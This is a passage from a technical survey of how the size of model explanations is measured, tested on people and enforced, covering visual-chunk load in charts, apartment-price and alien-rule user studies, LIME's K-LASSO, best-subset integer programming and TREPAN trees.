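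Rao writes that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function. This seems doubtful, because the measure gives the same value to a cluttered tree and a tidy one that make identical predictions, although people would find the tidy one easier to understand. It also ignores running time, as Suzuki and Wang's measure does. A short program can implement the rule "Refuse if the application number is prime", but hardly anyone could apply the rule to a nine-digit number by hand.

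### Cognitive load in charts

Researchers can estimate an explanation's difficulty from the time people take to read it, rather than from its content. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) did this in *COGAM* for charts of additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each feature and add them up. A chart can show a feature's contribution as a curve, a straight line or, if it is linear, a single bar whose length represents the weight.

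Earlier research on graphs found that people take longer to understand a line when its direction changes more often. Abdul and colleagues therefore divide each curve into visual chunks at its peaks and troughs. A curve with one peak has two chunks, and in general a curve has one more chunk than it has turning points. The cognitive load of the whole display is proportional to a weighted total:

$$\text{load} \propto N_{\text{chunks}} + \alpha N_{\text{lines}} + \beta N_{\text{bars}}$$

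N_chunks is the total number of chunks in all the curves, N_lines is the number of straight-line graphs, and N_bars is the number of bars. The weights α and β express how much load a line or a bar adds compared with one chunk of a curve.

To estimate the weights, Abdul and colleagues asked people to study and memorise one of 27 charts about house prices, and recorded how long they took. Of 1,318 people who attempted the survey, 305 passed the screening, which included a test of graph reading. The best fit to the times t was

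$$\log t = 0.385 N_{\text{curves}} - 0.073 N_{\text{chunks}} + 0.071 N_{\text{lines}} + 0.049 N_{\text{bars}} + \dots$$

where the dots stand for a constant and for terms based on the person's age and how well they later recalled the chart. The equation accounts for about a third of the variation in log reading time (R² = 0.34).

The negative coefficient is surprising because it means more chunks went with shorter reading times for a fixed number of curves. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people process several chunks of a curve as a batch. They combined the two terms into a single load of 0.039 per chunk because most of the curves had a similar number of chunks, about 3.4 on average. This is reasonable for curves like those they tested, but it makes the measure unreliable as a guide to smoothing. If a designer smooths a curve from four chunks to two, the load formula predicts faster reading,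 but the original equation predicts slower reading.

Abdul and colleagues report α = 1.83 and β = 0.686. α is the ratio of a line's coefficient to a chunk's. β appears to compare a bar with a straight line, but the load formula needs a comparison with a chunk, which would be about 1.23. Five bars have a load of about 3.4 with the published β and 6.2 with 1.23. Two typical curves have a load of about 6.8, so they are twice as hard to read as five bars with the published β but only slightly harder with 1.23.

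Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure depends on how an explanation looks. The same linear relationship gets a lower score as a bar than as a line. The measure applies only to charts of this kind, so it gives no value for the loan tree. Abdul and colleagues also assume that finding a feature on the page takes no effort. Since their participants had to memorise the charts, the weights may be wrong for someone who can keep the explanation in front of them.

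### Why five weights are not five leaves

A regulator might want to limit all explanations to five parts, whatever their form. The rule would treat different forms very unequally. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has at least three of five warning signs, such as a missed payment or a recent change of address. A weighted sum can express this with five weights of 1 and a cut-off at 3. A decision tree has to keep asking until it has found three signs present or three absent, and there are 20 ways for that to happen:

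$$2 \times \left[\binom{2}{2} + \binom{3}{2} + \binom{4}{2}\right] = 2 \times (1 + 3 + 6) = 20$$

So the tree needs 20 leaves to match a sum with five weights. The ratio of leaves to weights also varies between models. For a model that refuses anyone with at least 8 of 15 warning signs, the sum needs 15 weights and the tree needs 12,870 leaves.

Some patterns are easier to express with a tree than with a weighted sum. Suppose the model flags an application if it is for a joint account or has a second signature, but not both. A tree with four leaves can express this, but no weighted sum of the two facts can. Suppose the weights are a and b, and the sum flags totals of at least t. Since either fact alone triggers a flag, a and b must each be at least t. An application with neither fact has a total of zero and goes unflagged, so t must be above zero. With both facts, the total is a + b, which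 is at least 2t and therefore above t, so the sum would flag an application that the model doesn't. More precise weights wouldn't help, and there are no more features to add unless someone defines a new one, such as "both facts are true".

A limit of five allows different behaviour in each family of explanations, so researchers who compare a weighted sum with five weights to a decision tree with five leaves haven't held complexity constant. They can use description length or operation counts as a common unit, but the comparison then depends on the encoding or procedure they choose.

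### Renaming a complicated quantity

Defining a new feature can make an explanation shorter without making it easier to understand. In an extreme case, a developer could define "credit risk" as the output of the trained model and offer the rule "refuse if credit risk is high". The rule has one feature, one condition and zero entropy, a reader can apply it with one comparison, and it agrees with the model on every applicant. But the reader learns nothing from it about how income or age affects the decision.

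Milder versions are common in practice. The loan rule in the Anchors paper has a single condition, a FICO score of 649 or lower, but the score condenses a person's credit history. Suppose a bank defines "affordability" as income minus rent, minus debt payments, minus 200 for each child, and refuses anyone below 300. This rule also has one condition, but a reader who has to work out affordability needs four figures, one multiplication, three subtractions and a comparison.

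Narayanan and colleagues partly address this problem by counting cognitive chunks, the new concepts an explanation defines, separately from its length. Each new concept then adds to the explanation's complexity, but "affordability" counts as one chunk whether its definition takes one line or forty. A description-length measure could account for this difference by including the full definition of every new term, and an operation count could do so by counting from an agreed list of basic inputs.

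Such a correction can also overstate complexity. For example, a measure that always broke the FICO score into its components would rate the rule as harder than it is for a loan officer who already treats the score as one chunk.

### Three tests for a complexity measure

A measure should predict how well people perform with an explanation, because the limit exists to fit human capacity. Slack and colleagues cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument that researchers need to check a proxy against people's behaviour before using it in place of user studies. The measure should also be computable, or nobody can tell whether an explanation meets the limit. Relabelling should not lower it, or developers can meet any limit by inventing terms.

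| Measure | Predicts performance | Computable | Withstands relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of parts | Partly, within one family | Yes | No |
| Entropy of shares | Uncertain | Yes | No |
| Operation count | Time; accuracy clearly only for trees | Yes | If it starts from agreed inputs |
| Description length | Uncertain | Yes, in a given code | If it includes definitions |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Doubtful | No | Up to a constant, from agreed inputs |
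| Visual chunks | Reading time for some charts | Yes | No |

There is little evidence on how most of these measures relate to people's performance. Slack and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues in which people took longer with more complex decision sets, though their accuracy didn't change significantly. Lage and colleagues also used feedback from people to choose among measures of a tree, such as number of nodes and average path length. The choice varied with the dataset, so a measure that works for one set of trees may not work for another.

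Merging features always makes the plain counts misleadingly low, and it usually lowers entropy as well. If income and age each have a share of 0.5 and both contribute to refusal, replacing them with "applicant profile" reduces the entropy from 0.69 to zero. The visual-chunk measure has the same weakness, since one bar for "applicant profile" scores lower than two bars for income and age.

Kolmogorov complexity does better, because a program that starts from income and age must include the calculation of the profile. But if the bank supplies the profile as an input, the program can read it instead of calculating it. The protection therefore comes from fixing the list of inputs in advance. A description length with the same fixed list would give much of the same protection and, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, could be computed.

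To predict how well readers perform with an explanation, a measure of complexity would have to account for what they already know. The same FICO rule would need one size for a loan officer and another for a first-time applicant.

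## What experiments with people show about explanation size

Researchers test how explanation size affects readers by giving people larger and smaller explanations and recording how well they use them. In the two most detailed sets of experiments, the explanation showed the model's exact rule or formula, so people's mistakes can't be due to the explanation misrepresenting the model. Larger explanations generally took longer to use or were harder to apply. The experiments also found that an explanation can help people predict a model's output without helping them notice that the output is wrong.

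### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

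The two-feature model's predictions follow this formula, in dollars:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The eight-feature model used these three numbers and six more weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mostly chose apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so for those apartments only the display differed.

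The first experiment had 1,250 participants, of whom 252 worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The difference between their guess and the model's prediction is the simulation error.

Simulation errors were smallest on average for people who saw the two-feature formula and largest for those who saw the eight-feature formula. The gap between these groups was $129,000, or about 11% of the average sale price of $1.2 million. The two groups with hidden weights were in between, so people who saw the eight-feature formula did worse on average than people who saw no formula. This second comparison is less certain than the first because the reported test compared the eight-feature group with the other three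 combined, including the two-feature group, which had the smallest errors. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave similar results.

Being able to simulate the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, people's estimates were about as far from the model's predictions with the visible two-feature model as with the hidden eight-feature model. People would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of $50,000 reliably, so it could have missed a smaller one. The groups' average errors in estimating the sale price differed by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price.

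The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved towards the model's prediction m. They gave a first estimate u₁ without the model and a revised estimate u₂ after seeing its prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

The value is 0 if a person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. Group averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.64. The planned comparison, between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, again showed no significant difference. But an analysis in the appendix suggests that people gave more weight to the visible models, which both averaged 0.64, than to the hidden ones. The number of features had no significant effect.

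### Simulating a model and catching its errors

People who can predict a model's output might be expected to notice when the output makes no sense. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an artificial apartment that had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives

$$350{,}000 \times 3 + 1{,}000 \times 726 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

The model's prediction of $1.5 million (rounded) is almost certainly too high, because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. The researchers had expected people who could see the weights to correct the price more than people who couldn't. Instead, they stayed closer to the model's prediction (p = 0.003, so a difference this large would be rare if visibility had no effect). Those who saw the two-feature model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average.

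The test also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People without a model came closer to the real price than people who had one. Among those with a model, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. People who simulated the model well had just entered a high guess and may have stayed near it when estimating the real price. The visible weights may also have drawn their attention away from the apartment's strange layout. In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before seeing any model, and visible weights no longer significantly affected how well they corrected the errors.

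The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the second cause. It used only the two-feature model and left out the step where people guessed its prediction. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with visible weights again corrected the model less than people with hidden weights. With the message, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. This fits the idea that people had overlooked the unusual combination, though the experiment didn't record where they looked or what they were thinking.

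These results are mainly evidence about the effect of showing a model's weights, and less about the effect of its size. For the three-bathroom apartment, the number of features had no significant effect in the first experiment but did in the second and third. The problem occurred even with a formula of only two features, so a stricter size limit would hardly have prevented it, and a short warning worked better.

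The participants were laypeople working with linear models in one housing market. The eight-feature formula may also have been hard for reasons other than its length. It gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, to account for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and people could easily have taken that for a mistake.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, compared several ways a set of rules can become more complex. They wrote rules about the food preferences of imaginary aliens, and parallel rules about medicines for the aliens' illnesses, so nobody could have prior knowledge of either subject. A typical rule listed a few conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy", and the kinds of food the alien would accept under them.

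Participants used these rules to work out a recommendation that would satisfy the alien (simulation), to answer verification questions, and to decide whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien's situation changed (counterfactual questions).

Each participant took part in one of six experiments, which covered three kinds of complexity in the two domains. The first was size, with 2, 5 or 10 lines of rules and 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. The second was the number of new concepts (cognitive chunks), from 1 to 5. The third was repetition, with each relevant condition appearing 2 to 5 times.

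The table gives the estimated effect of adding one unit of each. Where the two domains differed, it shows both values as a range.

| Addition | Extra response time | Extra difficulty on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.0–1.2 seconds | 0.05 |
| One output term | 1.6–2.4 seconds | 0.12 |
| One cognitive chunk | 5.9–6.0 seconds | 0.18–0.25 |
| One repetition | 0.9–1.9 seconds, not significant | 0.06–0.07, not significant |

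At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds about eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24. The effect of new concepts on time was significant in both domains. The effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one, after a correction for the large number of tests. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which domain that was.)

Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry more about new concepts and length than about repetition. But the comparison between concepts and lines isn't quite even. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer report on the same experiments, that participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer. In the experiments on size, each relevant condition appeared three times however many lines there were, so people could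 probably skip many of the extra lines after a glance. Being able to skip lines but not concepts may explain some of the gap between six seconds and one.

The way a concept was presented also affected how long people took. Suppose a bank's rules often use the condition "under two years of credit history or fewer than three accounts". The bank could define this once as "thin file" and use that name, or write the condition out each time. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer with named concepts than with concepts written out in full. Lage and colleagues had expected the named version to be faster, since it makes the rules shorter. Participants may have lost time looking up the definitions. These concepts were new to everyone, though, and familiar names might work better.

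Lage and colleagues wrote only one set of rules by hand for each combination of settings and shuffled the terms between tasks. An unusually awkward set could therefore have affected the results for its size.

### Speed and accuracy

In these experiments, complexity affected accuracy much less clearly than it affected response time. Length, new concepts and repetition had no significant effects on accuracy after correction for multiple tests. This is probably partly because participants were instructed to put accuracy before speed, so people who found the rules hard could take longer and still get the answer right.

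An effect that isn't statistically significant can still be large enough to matter. In one domain, the estimated effect of output terms implies that going from two terms to five would reduce accuracy from, say, 90% to about 86%. A bank with 100,000 applicants might care about that difference even though the experiment couldn't confirm it.

Excluding participants may also have hidden some errors. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mostly because the others hadn't answered a full set of practice questions correctly. Some of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, while others may have found rules of any length difficult. The results therefore come from people who could already use the rules reasonably well.

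Slack and colleagues did find that complexity affected accuracy. In their 2019 study of operation counts, 1,000 people worked through decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks by hand. They calculated an output, then worked out how a small change to the input would affect it. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and their accuracy clearly fell for trees. Long calculations give people many chances to make a mistake, so taking more time doesn't necessarily prevent errors.

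The form of an explanation can matter as well as its length. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), people answered questions about credit decisions using tables, trees and rules. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with the tables. But Lage and colleagues mention an older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, so tables may not be best for every purpose.

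A designer choosing between time and accuracy should consider what the reader will do with the explanation. A loan officer who checks 200 refusals a day would lose 20 minutes if each one took six seconds longer. An applicant reading one refusal letter would hardly notice the six seconds, but would care a great deal about misunderstanding the letter.

### Liking an explanation and performing well with it

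Asking people how they feel about an explanation is easier than testing them, and the results sometimes match. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people rated rules as harder when the rules took longer to use. But participants received a fixed fee of $3, so working faster raised their hourly pay, which may have influenced the ratings.

In the first apartment experiment, people with the visible two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow the predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was smaller in the second experiment and no longer significant.

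Other studies suggest that people sometimes find longer explanations more convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgements of how plausible rules of different lengths were. They found no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones. A rule with more conditions may seem to give more reasons, even if some conditions add little.

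In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with explanations written by language models. They showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when they were no more accurate. The explanations were prose arguments for an answer, not surrogates that a reader could run on a new input, so the finding concerns persuasion more than simulatability. Still, a developer who chooses a length by asking readers how convinced they are could end up with explanations that are too long.

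More detail can also make people rely on a system too much. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and colleagues (2015) of software that supports medical decisions. Overly detailed explanations increased clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the software too heavily. When explanations were short or absent, clinicians avoided this over-reliance but trusted the software less. Whether more or less trust is better depends on how often the software is right.

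Yet longer explanations sometimes improve understanding. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how much of a recommendation system's reasoning their explanations covered, and how accurate the explanations were. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the study found that complete coverage helped people form a correct picture of the system more than strict accuracy did, but that people lost trust when accuracy was too low. Participants were trying to understand the system as a whole, so an explanation that left parts out would put them at a disadvantage.

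### Is there a universal threshold?

None of these experiments found an explanation size beyond which human performance collapsed, but they weren't well suited to finding one. If there were such a size, regulators could set the limit just below it.

The apartment experiments showed that people simulated a two-feature formula much better than an eight-feature one. They tested only those two sizes, so they don't show whether performance declined steadily in between or fell suddenly at, say, five features. Showing the weights instead of hiding them seems to have changed from a help to a hindrance somewhere between two and eight features, but this applies to one particular task and could happen without any sudden drop in performance.

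Lage and colleagues tested three lengths, and the longest had only ten lines. They also fitted a straight line to the response times, which assumes every extra line of rules adds the same amount of time. A sudden increase after the seventh line of rules would only make the fit steeper. Abdul and colleagues made a comparable assumption in *COGAM*, where each additional visual chunk lengthens the predicted reading time by the same proportion. In a further study with 398 users, they compared their charts with simpler and more complex alternatives. They report that their method could reduce cognitive load without making the underlying model less accurate, but they didn't identify a load at which readers fail.

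A better test would use many sizes, from very easy to nearly impossible, and keep the form and task the same. Even if it found a sharp drop, the size at which the drop occurred would probably apply only to that form and task. The results by task already make a universal threshold unlikely. Lage and colleagues estimate that, for rules of the same size, switching from simulation to a counterfactual question multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.24 in one domain and 0.18 in the other. If 90% of people answered the simulation question correctly, these estimates would imply that 69% in the first domain and 62% in the second answered the counterfactual question correctly. The same rules could therefore meet an 80% standard for one task and fail it for the other.

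Any threshold would probably vary between readers too, as the large number of people who failed the practice questions suggests.

### Setting a limit from performance data

A gradual decline is enough to set a limit once someone decides how much success is required. For example, suppose a bank explains refusals with a set of rules, and wants applicants to be able to work out whether paying off a debt would change the decision. It requires 80% of applicants to get this right within two minutes. The bank could then find the largest acceptable set of rules as follows:

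1. It writes sets of rules of several sizes in the same form, with several examples of each size so that one awkward set doesn't decide the result.
2. It recruits people who resemble its applicants and randomly assigns each of them to a size.
3. It counts an answer as a success only if the answer is correct and arrives within two minutes.
4. It calculates the success rate for each size, with a margin for chance.
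5. It sets the limit at the largest size for which that size and every smaller one meet the standard.

If L(k) is the lower end of the plausible range for the success rate at size k, and q is the required rate, the limit is

$$K = \max\{k : L(k') \ge q \text{ for every tested } k' \le k\}$$

Here are some invented results for 1,000 people, with 200 assigned to each size. The last column is a one-sided 95% lower bound.

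| Rules in the set | Correct within two minutes | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 186 | 93% | 90% |
| 4 | 180 | 90% | 87% |
| 6 | 170 | 85% | 81% |
| 8 | 150 | 75% | 70% |
| 12 | 110 | 55% | 49% |

The limit would be six rules. With only 50 people per size and about the same success rates, the lower bound for six rules would be about 77%, so the limit would fall to four. The bank could raise it again by testing more people. It could also lower its requirement to 70%, which would put the eight-rule set on the borderline.

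Counting only correct answers within the time limit prevents people from making up for a difficult explanation by taking longer than they would in practice. Lage and colleagues' estimates suggest that 12 extra seconds would cover about ten more lines or two more concepts for an average participant, but these averages don't show what share of people would finish by a deadline. Their times also come only from people who answered correctly.

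The bank shouldn't exclude people who struggle with rules from its test, because it can't screen them out as applicants. Lage and colleagues kept 41% of their recruits in the analysis. If everyone they excluded would also have failed with the bank's rules, a 90% success rate among the rest would mean that only 37% of all recruits succeeded. That assumption is pessimistic, since many of those excluded might have done better with training or a stronger incentive.

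If the rules are a surrogate, people can apply them perfectly and still be wrong about the model. Suppose readers correctly work out the surrogate's yes-or-no answer 85% of the time, and the surrogate agrees with the model on 93% of the cases tested. If the two kinds of error are independent, readers will be right about the model in

$$0.85 \times 0.93 + 0.15 \times 0.07 \approx 0.80$$

of cases. (The second term covers cases where the reader's mistake happens to cancel out the surrogate's.) The bank should therefore score answers against the model's actual decisions as well as against the rules.

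A size limit on explanations meant to help people catch a model's errors needs a separate test, because people who can simulate a model may still miss its errors. The test should include cases where the model is clearly wrong, like the three-bathroom apartment, and a group that sees the model's output without any explanation. If that group catches more errors than every group shown an explanation, whatever its size, shortening the explanation may not solve the problem. The bank could then try what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose: warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, or hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them.

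## How a size limit is enforced

Once a bank has decided how large an explanation its applicants can use, it needs a procedure that finds a good explanation within that limit. A text with 100 different words, for example, offers about 1.2 billion ways to choose six of them, and each choice gives a different weighted sum. Because there can be so many candidates, most procedures search only some of them. The procedures differ in what they guarantee about the result.

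### Limit, penalty or fidelity floor

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) treats size, fidelity and coverage as quantities that a designer can either fix in advance or trade off against each other. If coverage is fixed, there are three main ways to set up the problem. The error of the surrogate g, written E(g), is its disagreement with the model on the chosen inputs.

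- A hard limit: minimise E(g) among surrogates with Ω(g) ≤ K.
- A penalty: minimise E(g) + λΩ(g), where λ is the price of each unit of size.
- A fidelity floor: minimise Ω(g) among surrogates with E(g) ≤ ε.

The penalty can miss solutions that the other two find. Suppose the lowest possible error is 100 with no features, 90 with one feature and 40 with two. For the penalty to select one feature, that option has to cost no more than either of the others:

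$$90 + \lambda \le 100 \quad \text{and} \quad 90 + \lambda \le 40 + 2\lambda$$

A penalty of λ per feature never selects the one-feature surrogate, because the first feature reduces the error by only 10 and the second reduces it by 50. Selecting one feature over none requires λ to be at most 10, while selecting one over two requires it to be at least 50. The penalty selects no features if λ is above 30 and two if λ is below 30. A hard limit of K = 1 does select the one-feature surrogate, and so does a floor that allows errors up to 95.

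In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) also note that, for weighted sums, limiting the number of non-zero weights to K is a different problem from adding a penalty of strength λ on that number, and that there is no clear correspondence between λ and K.

The missed surrogate is arguably a poor one anyway, because a second feature would improve it so much. That is a good reason to use two features if readers can cope with two. If they can cope with only one, the bank must choose under the penalty between an empty explanation and one that is too long. A penalty makes more sense when the burden on readers grows steadily with size, for example when each extra rule takes a loan officer a few more seconds.

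A hard limit bounds only the size of an explanation, a fidelity floor bounds only its error, and a penalty bounds neither. A bank can impose both a limit and a floor, but there may be no explanation that meets both. In the example, no surrogate has at most one feature and an error of at most 50, so the bank would have to relax one of the requirements or explain the model over a smaller region.

### K-LASSO step by step

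The LIME objective adds Ω(g) to the error, so it looks like a penalty. But for text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues define Ω so that it acts as a hard limit:

$$\Omega(g) = \infty \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert w_g \rVert_0 > K\big]$$

‖w_g‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights, and the bracket equals 1 if that number exceeds K and 0 otherwise. A sum with more than K weights therefore has an infinite cost, while all shorter sums have a cost of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this problem intractable to solve directly, so they approximate the solution with K-LASSO. For a text, the whole procedure goes like this:

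1. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the text by deleting words at random. It also varies how many words it keeps, so some copies are nearly complete and others nearly empty.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of the class it is explaining.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02.
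4. It fits a weighted sum with the lasso, a method that penalises the absolute size of the weights. It starts with a penalty so high that all weights are zero, then lowers the penalty until K words have entered the sum.
5. It discards the lasso's weights and refits the K chosen words by least squares.

In step 4, the lasso solves

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\big(f(z_i) - w \cdot z'_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

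for a whole range of λ. This sequence of solutions is the lasso path, and *S-LIME* (2021) describes how an algorithm called LARS computes all of it efficiently.

A fixed λ wouldn't enforce a limit of K features. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and scaled so that the lasso moves each least-squares weight towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. For one prediction, the least-squares weights are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. With λ = 0.4, they become 0.20, 0.05 and 0, so two features remain. For another prediction, the weights are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.08, and the same λ removes all three. No single λ leaves exactly two features in both cases. K-LASSO avoids this by using the penalty only to choose features and stopping once it has K of them. It then refits the weights because the lasso also shrinks those it keeps. In the first case, refitting restores the two remaining weights from 0.20 and 0.05 to 0.40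 and 0.25.

K-LASSO guarantees that the explanation has at most K weights, but not that it uses the best K features. A second run may also choose different features, because the altered copies are random. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes a partial remedy in which sampling continues until each selection passes a statistical test. Keeping the overall error rate at 10% for five features requires a 2% significance level for each test. This correction assumes that features never leave the LASSO path after entering it, but they can. Even when the selection is stable, the weighted sum may approximate the model poorly, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating its fidelity on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user.

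People who use the LIME software may not be running K-LASSO. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* calls it the package's default, but the LIME documentation lists the lasso path only as an option. By default, the package adds features one at a time if the limit is six or fewer. Above six, it fits a weighted sum of all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The default limit for tabular data is ten features, so an unmodified run on a table uses the second method. The final fit uses ridge regression, which shrinks the weights somewhat, instead of least squares.

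### Greedy selection and exact search

Forward selection adds features one at a time, always choosing the one that improves the fit most, and never removes any. It is fast, but an early choice can turn out to be a poor one.

Suppose a model's score is the sum of an applicant's missed payments and recent moves, which are unrelated and vary equally. The bank also has a "risk grade", which is the sum of the same two facts plus random noise that varies as much as each fact does. The grade alone explains two-thirds of the variation in the score, while each fact alone explains half, so forward selection starts with the grade. Adding either fact raises the share to three-quarters, but the two facts without the grade would have explained all the variation.

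The lasso path also starts with the grade. The two facts are tied, so they then enter at the same moment, and the path goes from one feature to three without stopping at two. (Exact ties like this are rare in real data.)

To find the best K features with certainty, Bertsimas and colleagues use integer programming. They give each feature j a switch z_j that is either 0 or 1, and solve

$$\min_{w,z} \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |w_j| \le M z_j, \quad \sum_j z_j \le K$$

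where y_i is the output to imitate. If a switch is 0, the feature's weight has to be 0, and at most K switches can be 1. M is a constant at least as large as any weight in the best solution. If someone sets it too low, the program may return a different answer.

The solver searches for sums with lower error and also computes a lower bound on the error that any allowed sum could achieve. When the error of its best sum equals the lower bound, it has proved that no allowed sum is better. If it stops early with an error of 42 and a lower bound of 40, the user knows that no sum with K features has an error below 40. Forward selection and K-LASSO don't provide any such bound.

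The best-subset problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Older software could handle only about 30 features. Bertsimas and colleagues found provably optimal solutions in minutes for problems with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. With one or two thousand features and at most 100 examples, they found near-optimal sums in minutes but needed hours to prove how close to optimal they were. By comparison, Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) report in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* that standard software computed lasso solutions for 100 values of λ in under a hundredth of a second on a problem with 100 features and 500 examples.

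The extra time doesn't always lead to better predictions. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, exact search generally predicted better than the lasso when the data contained little noise, and worse when there was a lot. Forward selection performed much like exact search throughout. A version of the lasso that partly undoes the shrinkage of the weights did best overall. K-LASSO's refit is the extreme case of this approach, since it undoes all the shrinkage.

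These simulations tested learning from noisy data, but a surrogate usually imitates a model that always gives the same output for the same input. That should favour exact search. But when there are few samples, any model behaviour that a weighted sum can't express acts much like noise. LIME's altered copies also switch words on and off at random, which avoids many of the strong correlations found in real records, so forward selection probably makes fewer mistakes like the one with the risk grade on these copies.

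On some datasets, short sums found by different methods differ greatly in how well they fit. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) gives an example with social statistics such as divorce rates and crowded housing. Ordinary least squares explained 84% of the variation, a short sum found by integer programming explained 81%, and a short sum from the lasso explained only 25%. Part of that gap may be due to the lasso's shrinkage of coefficients, which a refit would have removed.

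Some methods fall between the two extremes. *Learning Sparse Classifiers* (2020) combines a fast search that adjusts one weight at a time with small integer programs that search for better sets of features nearby. In the loan example, swapping the risk grade for the missing fact would produce the perfect pair. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) describes exact solvers as orders of magnitude slower than the heuristics it considers. This difference matters if a bank has to explain each refusal within seconds, but less so if running the model is already slow, as it was for Ribeiro and colleagues, who needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

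### Decision trees with a capped number of questions

TREPAN, the 1990s algorithm that grows a decision tree from a neural network's outputs, already had a size limit. Craven and Shavlik let the user set a maximum number of questions, and used 15 in their tests. Since TREPAN may have to stop before the tree is finished, the order in which it adds questions is important. It always expands the leaf where it could gain the most fidelity, measured by

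$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of applicants and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% but matches the network on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands this leaf first.

Ordinary tree algorithms run short of examples deep in the tree, because each question divides up the data. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial inputs that match the earlier answers on the path and using the network to classify them. It uses at least 1,000 examples for every question. But it draws each feature's value separately, so some of the artificial applicants may be unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years.

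A question in a TREPAN tree can be long because it can test whether at least m of n conditions hold. One question can test for "at least three of these five warning signs", where an ordinary tree needs 20 leaves. Craven and Shavlik therefore also counted symbols, with n symbols for a question about n conditions. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the training data.

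| Task | TREPAN's fidelity | Questions, TREPAN / C4.5 | Symbols, TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 | 20.8 / 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 | 23.8 / 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 | 36.0 / 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 | 20.8 / 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees had fewer questions in all four tasks but more symbols in three of them. The cap on the number of questions didn't limit how much each one contained. TREPAN never exceeds the cap, but it chooses questions greedily, so another tree of the same size could be more faithful to the model.

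### Caps on several parts of a rule set

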